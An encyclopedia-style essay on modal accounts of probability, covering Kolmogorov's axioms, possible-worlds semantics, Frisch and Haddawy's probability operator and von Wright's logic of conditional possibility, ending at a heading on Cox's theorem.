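# Modal accounts of probability: reading probability statements as claims about possibility and necessity

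## Measures, possible worlds and the question between them

Modal accounts of probability are theories in logic and philosophy that group probability statements with statements about what may or must be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* describes modal words, such as "possibly", "may" and "must", as qualifying the truth of a judgement. "It may rain" means that rain is among the things that could happen. On a modal account, "there is an 80% chance of rain" makes the same kind of claim and adds a number. The standard mathematical treatment, from Kolmogorov's *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1950, first published in German in 1933), uses no modal words. It treats a probability as the size of a set, much as an area is the size of a region.

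Philosophers have mostly treated the question of what kind of claim "there is an 80% chance of rain" is as a question about where the number comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts. A forecaster might mean that the pressure charts support rain to that degree, that she is fairly confident of it, or that the atmosphere itself has such a tendency, whatever anyone thinks. The modal question is about the form of the claim, and it arises for all three. "There is an 80% chance that" might attach to a sentence to make a new sentence, as "it is possible that" does, or it might assign a number to something, as "weighs 80 kilos" does. Or the speaker might only be showing how far she is prepared to commit herself, without describing anything. Someone can decide where the number comes from without deciding the form of the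 claim, because the formal systems in dispute fit all the common interpretations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) points out.

### One roll of a die as a probability space

Kolmogorov begins with a set of outcomes, which he calls elementary events. For one roll of a die there are six. An event is a set of outcomes: "the die lands even" is the set {2, 4, 6}, and "the die lands six" is the set {6}. Six outcomes yield 64 such sets, counting the empty one and the whole. For a finite number of events he lays down five axioms:

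1. The events form a field: the union, intersection and difference of any two events are events too.
2. The set of all outcomes is an event.
3. Every event A has a non-negative real number P(A), its probability.
4. The set of all outcomes has probability 1.
5. If A and B have no outcome in common, then P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B).

A sixth axiom, continuity, extends the fifth to infinite sequences of events, but it is not needed for the die. The outcomes, the events and the function P together make up a probability space.

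The axioms imply that P(not-A) = 1 − P(A), because an event and its complement share no outcome and together exhaust the set. They also imply that the empty set has probability 0. If each face of the die has probability 1/6, an even number has probability 1/2. When two events overlap, the probability of the outcomes they share must be subtracted once from the sum. For example, "odd or less than four" has probability 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, because 1 and 3 are in both events. The axioms do not require the die to be fair, since a die with probability 1/2 for six and 1/10 for every other face also satisfies them.

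Conditional probability is the probability of one event given another. Kolmogorov defines it as a ratio:

P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

The probability that a fair die lands one, given that it lands odd, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. For a fixed condition B, the conditional probabilities also satisfy the axioms, so someone who learns that the number is odd can move to a new measure on the same outcomes, which assigns 1/3 to each of 1, 3 and 5 and 0 to the rest.

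Kolmogorov assigns probabilities to sets, and the mathematics does not depend on what their members are. He includes a glossary for readers who think in terms of events. In it, the empty set is an "impossible" event, the whole set is an event that "must occur", and when B is a subset of A, the occurrence of A follows inevitably from that of B. These modal terms describe the sets in words, but no axiom depends on them.

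### The same die in possible worlds

A possible world is one complete way things could be. The actual world is everything there is, and the other worlds are ways everything might have gone instead. Leibniz used the phrase, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* traces its modern use to logicians of the 1940s to 1960s, among them Rudolf Carnap, Jaakko Hintikka and Saul Kripke, who needed a way to say when sentences with "necessarily" and "possibly" are true. For the die, six worlds are enough, w₁ to w₆, one for each number. The sentence "the die lands even" is true at w₂, w₄ and w₆, and these three worlds are its truth set.

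Logicians write □A (box) for "necessarily A" and ◇A (diamond) for "possibly A". Truth tables can define "not" and "and", but not □ or ◇. At w₆, "the die lands six" and "the die lands on a number from one to six" are both true, but only the second is necessary, so evaluating □A requires looking at other worlds. In the simplest scheme, □A is true when A is true at every world, and ◇A is true when A is true at some world. ◇A is therefore equivalent to ¬□¬A, so A is possible when its negation is not necessary.

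That scheme is too rigid for most uses, because what is possible can vary with the situation. Suppose that the die has landed under a cup and that a friend who has looked tells you truthfully whether the number is odd or even. If it landed on one, the worlds still open to you are w₁, w₃ and w₅. If it landed on two, they are w₂, w₄ and w₆. Logicians record this with an accessibility relation, which fixes for each world the worlds that count as possible from there. A Kripke model, as the textbook *Logic 2* defines it, has three parts: a non-empty set of worlds W, an accessibility relation R on W, and a function V that gives each simple sentence the set of worlds at which it is true. The rules for the two symbols become:

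- □A is true at w when A is true at every world accessible from w.
- ◇A is true at w when A is true at some world accessible from w.

In the example "necessarily, the number is odd" is true at w₁ and false at w₂.

Different conditions on the accessibility relation give different logics. The relation is serial when, for each world, at least one world is accessible from it. Without seriality, there can be a dead end, a world from which no world is accessible. At a dead end, □A is true for every A, because there is no accessible world where A is false, and ◇A is false for every A, because there is no accessible world where A is true. Seriality rules out dead ends and so secures the law □A → ◇A.

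Transitivity means that if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w. The corresponding law is □A → □□A, which fails if you can read the die only to within one. The worlds accessible from w₃ are then w₂, w₃ and w₄, so "at most four" is necessary at w₃. But w₅ is accessible from w₄, so "at most four" is not necessary at w₄. Since w₄ is accessible from w₃, "at most four" is necessary at w₃ but not necessarily necessary.

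A relation is Euclidean if any two worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other, and the corresponding law is ◇A → □◇A. A relation is reflexive if every world is accessible from itself, and the corresponding law is □A → A, which means that whatever is necessary is true. A relation is symmetric if, whenever one world is accessible from another, the second is also accessible from the first. A relation that is reflexive, transitive and symmetric is an equivalence relation. It divides the worlds into separate groups, and within each group every world is accessible from every other, as when the friend's report divides the six worlds into odd and even. Three combinations of conditions have names that recur in the literature on probability.

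| Logic | Accessibility relation | Laws | A case with the die |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | serial and transitive | □A → ◇A; □A → □□A | A player may roll again as often as she likes and keep her highest number. The accessible worlds are the numbers she can still finish on. |
| KD45 | serial, transitive and Euclidean | those of D4, and ◇A → □◇A | A gambler is convinced that the number is even, however the die fell. From every world, w₂, w₄ and w₆ are accessible. |
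| S5 | an equivalence relation | those of KD45, and □A → A | The friend truthfully reports odd or even. |

The player's relation is not Euclidean, because from two she can still finish on three or on five, but from five she can no longer finish on three. It is reflexive, which D4 allows but does not require. The gambler's relation is not reflexive. If the die shows one, "necessarily even" is true for him although "even" is false. KD45 therefore suits belief, which can be mistaken, while S5 suits an idealised, infallible knowledge.

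### Two kinds of possibility, two levels of language

The examples have moved between two senses of "possible". Alethic modality concerns what could or must be so regardless of what anyone knows, while epistemic modality concerns what could or must be so given some body of evidence or knowledge. Suppose the die under the cup shows four. "It could have landed six" is true in the alethic sense for everybody. "It may have landed six" is true for someone who has not looked and false for the friend who has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains that an epistemic possibility is a way the actual world might yet turn out to be, so epistemic possibilities, unlike alethic ones, vary between people and over time.

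Something can be possible in one sense but not in the other. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but a person who does not know which can properly say that it may be either. Conversely, human beings could have failed to exist, but nobody's evidence leaves that open. In the rain sentence, eighty per cent may describe how far the state of the air leaves rain open or how far the charts do, and a logic suited to one reading may be wrong for the other.

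The word "probability" can belong to the object language or to the metalanguage. The object language is the language whose sentences a logician studies, and the metalanguage is the one in which she talks about them. In "the German sentence 'es regnet' is true", German is the object language and English the metalanguage. "The sentence 'it will rain' has probability 0.8" also belongs to the metalanguage, because it mentions a sentence and assigns it a number. To express probability in the object language, a logician adds a probability operator, a symbol that turns a sentence A into a new sentence stating how probable A is. She can then negate the new sentence, join it to another with "and" ("it is windy and there is an 80% chance of rain"), or apply the operator to it again ("there is a 50% chance that the chance of rain is 80%").

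A logic that assigns probabilities to sentences need not have degrees of truth. In *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013), a sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true, and the claim that this probability lies in a given interval is either true or false.

### Where the two sets of tools meet, and who disagrees

The two pictures of the die are nearly the same. The outcomes are the worlds, and the event "even" is the truth set of the sentence "the die lands even". ◇A is true when the truth set of A includes some accessible world, and □A is true when it includes them all. P(A) is the share of the measure inside the truth set. One can also replace the set of accessible worlds with a probability distribution at each world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a minor adjustment to the semantics of modal logic. After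 the friend's report, the distribution at w₁ gives 1/3 to each of w₁, w₃ and w₅, which are the conditional probabilities found above. "There is a one in three chance that it landed on one" is then true at w₁ and false at w₂, as is "it may have landed on one".

The shared structure is not enough to show that probability is modal, since normalised lengths and masses also obey Kolmogorov's axioms and nobody takes length to be a kind of possibility. Some further reason is needed, and philosophers and logicians have drawn quite different lessons from the shared structure.

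Frisch and Haddawy (2013), in *Probability as a Modal Operator*, hold that probability is an operator akin to necessity, with values running from impossibility to necessity. The basic notion in von Wright's *A New System of Modal Logic* (1956) is "p is possible given q", which suggests that a probability is the degree of that possibility on the evidence. Modality can also be treated as coarse probability, so that "possible" and "necessary" are what remains when the numbers are removed. On Kolmogorov's approach, probability is a measure on events and needs no operator. The remaining view is that probability talk expresses a state of mind, so a speaker who says "might" or "probably" is hedging and attributes no special status to the event.

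The dispute continues, though mostly outside mathematics. In *The Modal Logic of the Calculus of Probability*, Cosyns (2025) observes that few mathematicians look for foundations beyond Kolmogorov's. He argues that events follow modal rather than classical rules, since two events can each be possible without being possible together, such as a die landing on one and landing on two in the same roll. The example is sound, but someone content with sets can reply that the two events have an empty intersection, which can be stated without a new logic.

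The positions differ on several points. One is whether possibility has degrees. Laplace defined probability by counting "equally possible" cases. Critics have answered that a thing is either possible or not, so "equally possible" must be a confusion or a disguised "equally probable". Anyone who defends a modal account that uses degrees of possibility needs to answer this objection. Another point is whether probability one is the same as necessity. Most parties accept that an event with positive probability can happen, but they disagree about whether only such events can happen. Kolmogorov denied that probability zero makes an event impossible.

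Writers also disagree about which claims about probability can be stated only with a probability operator, and about how much a logic containing one can prove. Another challenge to the analogy between probability and necessity is that two statements can each be probable while their conjunction is improbable, whereas the conjunction of two necessary truths is always necessary.

Finally, the two views differ about the truth of probability statements. If the forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, her statement is not obviously false. On the operator view, it was still true or false, depending on the chances or the evidence at the time. On the state-of-mind view, it described neither the chances nor the evidence, and the dry day gives no reason to call it false.

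## The argument that probability runs from impossibility to necessity

Frisch and Haddawy first made their case in 1988, at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. They wrote that many people in the field took a probability to be a kind of truth value, with 0 for false, 1 for true and the other numbers for something in between. Frisch and Haddawy kept the numbers but took 0 to mean impossible and 1 to mean necessary.

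### Probability as a truth value

One of their two opponents was Nilsson (1986), who wanted a logic for uncertain knowledge that would reduce to ordinary logic when nothing was uncertain. In *Probabilistic Logic*, he let truth values range from 0 to 1 and took the truth value of a sentence to be its probability. Because we often do not know whether a sentence is true in the actual world, he found it "convenient to imagine" a logic with intermediate values.

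His method starts by sorting possible worlds according to which sentences are true in them. Take three sentences, A, B and A → B, where A → B is false only if A is true and B is false. Only four of the eight ways to assign true or false to these sentences are consistent, so there are four groups of worlds. Each group gets a probability, the four probabilities add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the sum over the groups in which it is true. If A has probability 0.7 and A → B has probability 0.9, the probability of B can be anything from 0.7 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.6 to 0.9.

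The other opponent was Cheeseman, who argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that a probability measures someone's belief in a proposition given particular evidence. He described probability as a generalisation of predicate calculus, the logic of "every" and "some", in which the truth value of a formula given the evidence can be any number from 0 to 1. Frisch and Haddawy quote this sentence as an example of the mistake, but they leave out the next one, in which Cheeseman proposes to generalise the calculus by creating new propositions that state the probability of a given formula. A probability operator produces propositions of this kind, so he was closer to their view than the quotation suggests.

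### Three pairs of sentences about a coin

The main argument uses three pairs of sentences about the next toss of a coin. The sentences in each pair differ only in the position of "or".

| | "Or" on the inside | "Or" on the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The coin will land heads or tails. | The coin will land heads, or it will land tails. |
| Necessity | Necessarily, the coin will land heads or tails. | Necessarily it will land heads, or necessarily it will land tails. |
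| Probability one | The probability that it will land heads or tails is 1. | The probability of heads is 1, or the probability of tails is 1. |

This example assumes that the coin cannot land on its edge. The two sentences about truth are then either both true or both false. The two about necessity can differ, because the first is true of any ordinary coin, while the second is true only of a coin with two heads or two tails. With a fair coin, the first sentence about probability is true and the second is false, because heads and tails each have probability 1/2. The two sentences about probability can therefore differ, just as the two about necessity can. Frisch and Haddawy say that the reason is exactly the same in both cases, and conclude that probability forms a continuum between impossibility and necessity.

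The common reason is easier to see with two possible worlds, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. Ordinary truth concerns a single world, where "heads or tails" is true only because one of its halves is true. Necessity and probability one concern both worlds. "Heads or tails" is true in both, but heads makes it true in one and tails makes it true in the other, so neither half is true in both.

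### Sentences that call for an operator

Frisch and Haddawy add an argument from what people need to say. They write P with a number below it for "the probability is that number", and place the symbol in the object language. Their first example is "Jane plays the saxophone and is probably Miss America":

Plays-sax(Jane) ∧ P₀.₈(Miss-America(Jane))

This example is weak, because someone who keeps probability in the metalanguage can say that the sentence "Jane plays the saxophone" is true and that the sentence "Jane is Miss America" has probability 0.8.

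Nested probability statements are harder to express in a metalanguage. With probability operators, "There is a 50% chance that the coin is biased 2/3 in favour of heads" becomes P₀.₅P₀.₆₇(Heads). Without an operator, the inner claim already belongs to the metalanguage, so assigning it a probability requires a second metalanguage to describe the first, and each extra layer of probability requires another. Some sentences also mix the layers. If a forecaster gives probability 0.2 to "it is cloudy, and there is a 30% chance of rain", that probability applies to the conjunction of a plain statement about the sky and a statement about a chance.

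The hardest cases involve scope, the part of a sentence that an operator or a word such as "some" governs. Suppose that a cash box is missing, and that the police put the chance that one of the ten employees took it at 0.9. They suspect all ten equally and are sure that the thief acted alone. Each employee is then the thief with probability 0.09. Let "probably" mean "with probability above 1/2", and compare:

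- Probably, some employee is the thief: P₍>₀.₅₎ ∃x(Employee(x) ∧ Thief(x)).
- Some employee is probably the thief: ∃x(Employee(x) ∧ P₍>₀.₅₎ Thief(x)).

The symbol ∃x means "there is an x such that". The first sentence is true, since 0.9 is well above 1/2, and the second is false, since nobody exceeds 0.09. An employer who confused them might dismiss someone whose probability of being the thief is less than one in ten. The second sentence does imply the first, because if one particular employee were the thief with probability 0.7, the probability that some employee was the thief would be at least 0.7. "Some employee is the thief" amounts to a long "or", so this example has the same structure as the coin example, with ten possibilities instead of two.

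Nilsson's language cannot express the second sentence because it has no "some" outside the probability. Quotation does not directly help either. In "there is an x such that 'x is the thief' is probable", the quoted x is only a letter, so "there is an x" no longer governs it. With ten named employees, we can instead list ten sentences, one for each employee, and say that at least one is probable. The list becomes unwieldy for a large firm, and we cannot write it for a population whose members have no names without some further device.

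### Two plans for missile defence

A cartoon from 1985 suggested the other scope example. A general tells the President that plan A stops each Soviet missile with an 80% chance, and that plan B has an 80% chance of stopping all Soviet missiles. With ∀x for "for every x", the two descriptions are:

- Plan A: ∀x(Missile(x) → P₀.₈ Stopped(x)).
- Plan B: P₀.₈ ∀x(Missile(x) → Stopped(x)).

Suppose there are three missiles, and under plan A each one gets through with chance 0.2. The chance of stopping all three is lowest, at 0.4, when no two ever get through together, because the three failures then take up 0.6 of the probability. The rule for "and" in *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* gives the same bound in two steps: the chance of stopping the first two is at least 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the chance of stopping all three is at least 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4. The highest possible chance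 is 0.8, because stopping all three cannot be likelier than stopping any one of them. If the outcomes are independent, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

| Plan and pattern of failure | Chance of stopping all three | Chance of stopping none | Average number stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no two failures together | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| A, independent failures | 0.512 | 0.008 | 2.4 |
| A, all failures together | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
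| B, otherwise stops none | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| B, otherwise stops two | 0.8 | 0 | 2.8 |

Frisch and Haddawy conclude that plan B is at least as good as plan A. In their proof, plan B stops every missile with probability 0.8 and may stop some of them in the remaining cases, so each missile's chance of being stopped is at least 0.8, its chance under plan A. The conclusion is right if the President wants to stop every missile, or as many as possible on average, but it can fail for other aims. If the country could survive one warhead but not three, plan A with independent failures leaves a 0.008 chance of disaster, while plan B may leave a 0.2 chance. The formulas show that the plans differ, but choosing between them also requires judging how bad each outcome would be.

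The missile example also fits necessity less well than the coin example does. If the same three missiles exist in every world, "each missile is necessarily stopped" is equivalent to "necessarily, all are stopped", and the same holds for probability 1. The order of "every" and the probability operator matters only when the probability is below 1. A probability of 0.8 is like possibility in this respect, since each of three people may win a race that they cannot all win.

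### How much the coin sentences prove

An operator or a system of values is truth-functional when the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts. The coin example shows that probability is not truth-functional. "Heads or tails" and "heads or heads" both join two sentences of probability 1/2 with "or", yet the first has probability 1 and the second 1/2, so no table for "or" can give both results. Simple rules for "and" also fail. If the probability of "A and B" were always the smaller of the two probabilities, or their product, then "A and not-A" would have probability 0 only if A had probability 0 or 1. Since a contradiction must have probability 0, no sentence could have a probability between 0 and 1.

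*Incidence Calculus* (2013) applies the same fact to programs that reason under uncertainty, and proposes using sets instead of numbers as the values of sentences. The set for "A or B" is the union of the sets for A and B, so the value of the whole again depends only on the values of its parts. The probability can then be calculated from the set. Modal logicians use truth sets in the same way.

Nilsson, however, never treated his values as truth-functional. In his semantics every sentence is true or false at each world, and the probabilities of a sentence's parts usually only set bounds on the probability of the whole, as they did for B above. His method gives "heads or tails" the value 1 and "heads" and "tails" the value 1/2 each, as Frisch and Haddawy require. Their coin sentences are therefore an objection only to the name "truth value", not to his mathematics.

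Even the name is defensible if one gives up truth-functionality, which graded values do not require. In *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, Gaines starts from a basic logic with graded values and connectives that are not truth-functional. Adding the law of excluded middle, that "A or not-A" always holds, turns it into a standard probability logic. Adding truth-functionality instead takes it towards fuzzy logic, the logic of vague statements such as "it is cold outside", which can be true to a degree.

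A better objection to the name comes from a coin that has landed heads but is still covered by someone's hand. "It landed heads" is true, but its probability is 1/2 for a person who has not looked. If 1 meant true and 0 meant false, its probability would have to be 1. Nilsson avoids a contradiction by distinguishing ordinary truth in the actual world from his probabilistic truth value. His value of 1 means more than ordinary truth, namely truth in every world with nonzero probability, which is close to what Frisch and Haddawy mean by necessity.

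Many notions besides necessity fail to distribute over "or", so the coin example cannot show that the upper end of probability is necessity in particular. One can believe that a coin landed heads or tails without believing either. Dubois and Prade (2018), in *A Crash Course on Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, trace the limits of some three-valued logics to this failure. When the third value stands for "unknown", the truth table for "or" expresses "A is known or B is known" and cannot express knowledge of "A or B" alone. Similarly, a formal theory of arithmetic proves "S or not-S" for every sentence S, but if the theory is consistent and reasonably strong, there are sentences for which it proves neither S nor not-S. Spatial containment, which is not modal, also fails to distribute, since a road can lie wholly within France and Germany combined without lying wholly within either country.

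The argument needs more likeness between probability and modality than this, and there is some. In modal logic an operator □ is normal if it applies to every logical truth and satisfies □(A → B) → (□A → □B). It then holds of a conjunction whenever it holds of both conjuncts. "Has probability 1" meets both conditions. Every logical truth has probability 1, and if A → B and A both have probability 1, then by the bound used earlier B has probability at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The counterpart of possibility is "has probability above 0", which is true of A exactly when not-A does not have probability 1. The law □A → ◇A follows because 1 is above 0.

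These laws still do not single out necessity, because Dubois and Prade adopt the same ones for belief. To single it out, the argument would need to specify the worlds over which the probabilities are spread. Probability one resembles alethic necessity if those worlds are the ways the toss could go, but certainty on the evidence if they are the ways it may have gone for all somebody knows. The coin sentences are true on both readings. They also don't cover cases with infinitely many outcomes, where Frisch and Haddawy themselves hold that necessity is stronger than probability one.

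### Degrees of truth for a different sentence

Logicians who work with degrees of truth have an answer that accepts the coin argument. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* attributes much of the trouble in early probabilistic logic to a confusion between degrees of belief and degrees of truth. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) separate the two and then connect them in *Fuzzy Logic and Probability*, first published in 1995. They argue that the probability of A cannot be the degree of truth of A in a truth-functional logic, but can be the degree of truth of another sentence, "A is probable".

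"The coin will land heads" is then true or false as before, while "heads is probable" is true to degree 1/2. Sentences of the second kind combine by the rules of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. The negation of a sentence with value x has value 1 − x, and an implication from x to y has value 1 if x is no greater than y, and 1 − x + y otherwise. "Heads is probable or tails is probable", with "or" taking the larger of the two values, is true to degree 1/2, while "heads or tails is probable" is true to degree 1. The two sides of the third coin pair again have different values, this time in a truth-functional logic.

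For each ordinary sentence A, write f(A) for "A is probable". The theory has four groups of axioms, all true to degree 1:

1. f(A), where A is an axiom of classical logic.
2. f(A → B) → (f(A) → f(B)).
3. f(not-A) ↔ not-f(A).
4. f(A or B) ↔ [(f(A) → f(A and B)) → f(B)].

The fourth axiom expresses the addition of probabilities. For the coin, f(heads) is 1/2 and f(heads and tails) is 0, so the implication from the first to the second has value 1 − 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. The implication from this 1/2 to f(tails), also 1/2, has value 1, which is the probability of "heads or tails". Hájek and colleagues proved that the value assignments that satisfy the axioms are exactly the finitely additive probabilities. Their rules of proof also apply to statements with degrees. If "A is probable" holds to degree at least 0.7 and "A → B is probable" holds to degree at least 0.9, one can derive that "B is probable"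 holds to degree at least 0.6, the lower bound that Nilsson found by sorting worlds.

The second axiom has the same form as the law for a normal modal operator, with f in place of □, and it now holds for every degree of probability. The third has no counterpart for necessity, since tails need not be necessary when heads is not. The same paper also gives axioms for degrees of necessity. They keep the first two groups, add that a contradiction is necessary to degree 0, and replace the rest with the rule that "A and B" is as necessary as the less necessary of A and B. Heads and tails cannot both happen, so at least one of them must be necessary to degree 0, and if the coin is fair, both are by symmetry. The degree of possibility of each is 1 minus the other's degree of necessity, so each is possible to degree 1, but its probability is 1/2. A scale from impossibility to necessity is therefore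 compatible with the axioms of probability only if its intermediate points are not read as degrees of necessity in this sense.

Many-valued logicians concede a good deal to the modal account. Hájek and colleagues relate probability to a kind of two-valued modal logic, and Esteva, Garcia and Godo (2013), in *On Modal Logics for Qualitative Possibility in a Fuzzy Setting*, hold that uncertainty leads to modal logics and vagueness to many-valued ones. The remaining difference is whether a statement about probability is either true or false, or true to a degree. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025), in *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, treat this as a difference between precise and imprecise statements. If the chance of rain is 0.6, "the chance is at least 0.7" is false, but "the chance is not much less than 0.7" is true to degree 1 − 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.9. Both kinds of statement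 occur in ordinary speech, and translations that preserve entailment connect the many-valued approach with the better-known two-valued one.

More recent systems also allow modal words both inside and outside the scope of "probable". *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) presents a language that can assign a probability to "the other bidder knows that the item is rare", or say that somebody knows how probable something is. But the sentences to which "probable" applies cannot contain "probable" themselves, so the language still cannot directly express a 50% chance that the coin has a 2/3 bias, whereas Frisch and Haddawy's operator can apply to sentences that already contain it.

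## Probability as a degree of possibility given evidence

Frisch and Haddawy's operator applies to one sentence at a time, and P₀.₅(Heads) does not specify whose evidence the probability is based on. When the coin is under someone's hand, heads has a different probability for a person who has looked than for one who has not. An older tradition makes the evidence part of the modality by treating probability as the degree to which something is possible given the evidence.

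### Leibniz and the counting of cases

In 1665 Leibniz, then a law student, submitted a dissertation on rights that depend on a condition, such as a right to a sum of money if a ship returns from Asia. According to *Leibniz's Dual Concept of Probability* (Eisner, 2022), he placed an uncertain condition between impossibility and necessity, just as a fraction lies between 0 and 1. He could not calculate the fraction, but he could rank some conditions by likelihood. Other things being equal, "if the ship or the caravan arrives" is likelier than "if the ship arrives", which is likelier than "if both arrive".

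By 1678 Leibniz had defined probability as "the degree of possibility" in a manuscript on how gamblers should divide the stakes if they stop a game early. Suppose Anna needs one more round to win and Ben needs two. Two further rounds could go in four ways, and Anna wins the game in three of them. If the four ways are equally possible, her probability of winning is 3/4, and she should take three-quarters of the stakes. *Equipossibility (1678)* (2013) traces the definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases to Leibniz, about a century before Laplace, who usually gets the credit for it.

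The answer depends on which cases count as equally possible. Someone could also sort the outcomes of the two rounds by whether Anna wins none, one or two. She wins the game in two of these three cases, so if they were equally possible, her share would be 2/3. Leibniz's rule was to treat cases as equal when there is no reason to favour one over another. He explained "equally possible" as "equally easy", which the philosopher Ian Hacking takes to be a physical notion about how readily the world produces a result. Elsewhere Leibniz insisted that a probability is relative to the given circumstances and to what we know of them. Hacking concluded that Leibniz was probably confused, while Eisner argues that Leibniz could consistently use both notions.

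### Possible given something else

In 1956 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave this tradition a logic, whose basic expression is M(p/q), "p is possible given q". "p is necessary given q" means that not-p is impossible given q, or ¬M(¬p/q). Plain possibility is possibility given a tautology t, such as "it rains or it does not", which adds no information. Von Wright showed that the laws of several standard systems with a one-place "possibly", including S5, reappear in his system as laws about M(p/t).

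The core of the system has three axioms:

1. M(p/p) → ¬M(¬p/p). If p is possible given itself, then not-p is impossible given p.
2. M(p/q) ∨ M(¬p/q). Every condition leaves open either p or not-p, and perhaps both.
3. M(p ∧ q/r) ↔ M(p/r) ∧ M(q/r ∧ p). "p and q" is possible given r exactly when p is possible given r, and q is possible given r and p together.

"Even and above four" is possible for the die because it can land even and, if it does, it can still land above four.

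Von Wright distinguishes "p is possible given q" from "p and q are possible together", ◇(p ∧ q). His example comes from arithmetic. There are 25 prime numbers below 100, so "there are exactly 23" is impossible, and nothing is possible together with it. Yet "there are at least 21" fits with "there are exactly 23", and even follows from it, while "there are 25" contradicts it. Von Wright therefore counts "at least 21" as possible given "exactly 23", and "25" as impossible given it.

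If q is possible, the third axiom makes M(p/q) equivalent to the possibility of "p and q", so for ordinary evidence the two-place notion adds nothing when the only values are "possible" and "impossible". When possibility has degrees, the two can differ. On a fair die, "six" has probability 1/3 given "even", while "six and even" has probability 1/6.

The condition q need not be anybody's evidence. Von Wright also used his notation to separate physical from logical necessity. If someone lets go of a stone, it is physically necessary that the stone falls. Its fall is necessary given the release, but not logically necessary, because the released stone could hover in a possible world with different laws. The same form can therefore express both what is possible given the evidence and what is possible given the circumstances, much as Leibniz's "possible" did.

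### From "not possible" to "measure zero"

Von Wright then supposed that possibility given q has degrees, each measured by a single non-negative number P(p/q), and that an impossible p has measure 0. The middle column of the table shows his three axioms with "is not possible" replaced by "has measure 0". He then replaced these with the stronger axioms in the right-hand column.

| Axiom | With "measure 0" for "not possible" | Numerical axiom |
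|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(p/p) = 0 or P(¬p/p) = 0 | the same |
| 2 | P(p/q) and P(¬p/q) are not both 0 | P(p/q) + P(¬p/q) = 1 |
| 3 | P(p ∧ q/r) = 0 exactly when P(p/r) = 0 or P(q/r ∧ p) = 0 | P(p ∧ q/r) = P(p/r) × P(q/r ∧ p) |

The axioms in the right-hand column yield elementary probability theory. Kolmogorov's addition rule, for example, is now a theorem. By the second axiom, P(r/q ∧ p) and P(¬r/q ∧ p) add up to 1, so multiplying P(p/q) by their sum changes nothing:

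P(p/q) = P(p/q) × [P(r/q ∧ p) + P(¬r/q ∧ p)] = P(p ∧ r/q) + P(p ∧ ¬r/q).

The last step uses the third axiom twice. For a fair die, the probability of "even" is the probability of "even and above three" plus that of "even and not above three", which is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Dividing both sides of the third axiom by P(p/r), when it is not 0, also gives Kolmogorov's ratio for conditional probability.

Von Wright does not adopt P(p/p) = 1 as an axiom, although it seems obvious, because it would produce a contradiction when p is impossible. "The die lands six and does not land six" would have probability 1 given itself. By the third axiom, "six" and "not six" would then each have probability 1 on that condition, but by the second axiom their probabilities must add up to 1. He also doubts that anyone has a reliable intuition about the probability of "this square is round" given that this square is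 round.

Frisch and Haddawy want to assign probabilities to statements about probability, such as a 50% chance that a coin has a 2/3 bias, but von Wright's calculus does not allow this. P(p/q) is a number, so only an equation such as P(p/q) = 1/2 can be true or false, and von Wright lets only plain sentences take the places of p and q. His modal logic, however, has a version in which "possible" applies to statements about possibility.

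### Which steps the modal axioms force

Von Wright initially assumes only that the impossible has measure 0. The middle column also requires the converse, that whatever has measure 0 is impossible. Otherwise two possible steps with positive measure could lead to a possible conjunction with measure 0, and the "exactly when" in the third row would fail. Assuming the converse causes no problem for a die, but Kolmogorov rejected it for infinite sets of outcomes.

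Even with the converse, the modal axioms determine only when a measure is zero. They do not require the measure of "p and q" to be a fixed function of the two measures on the right, or the measure of not-p to depend only on that of p. Von Wright adds both requirements. For conjunction, he picks the product because it is the simplest function that is zero exactly when one of its factors is, though he notes that twice the product, x = 2yz, would also meet this condition. For negation, he needs the measures of p and not-p to add up to a constant other than 0, such as 1.

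These two choices depend on each other. Suppose that p is possible given r and that we use the doubled product. Since "p and t" is equivalent to p,

P(p/r) = 2 × P(p/r) × P(t/r ∧ p),

and so P(t/r ∧ p) must be 1/2. A contradiction has measure 0, so 1/2 is also what a sentence and its negation must add up to. With x = 2yz, every measure is therefore half the usual probability: a certainty has 1/2, and an even number on a fair die has 1/4. The alternative only changes the unit, as centimetres replace inches.

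Other choices change more than the unit. One is min(y, z), the smaller of the two numbers, which is also zero exactly when one of them is. Suppose one of three horses, A, B and C, must win a race, and a sentence has the value 0 if the condition makes it impossible, 1 if the condition makes it necessary, and 1/2 otherwise. This assignment satisfies all three entries in the middle column. The values of a sentence and its negation always add up to 1, and the value of a conjunction is always the smaller of the two values on the right of the third axiom. But "A wins" and "A or B wins" both have the value 1/2, and no change of unit can turn these values into probabilities. If the two sentences had the same probability, B would have probability 0, and by the same reasoning so would A and C, although one of the three must win.

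The values in the race are numerical labels for the ordinary modal categories of impossible, possible but not necessary, and necessary. They meet every condition that the modal axioms impose, so those axioms alone cannot yield probability, and the degrees must come from another source.

### Cox's theorem and its gap

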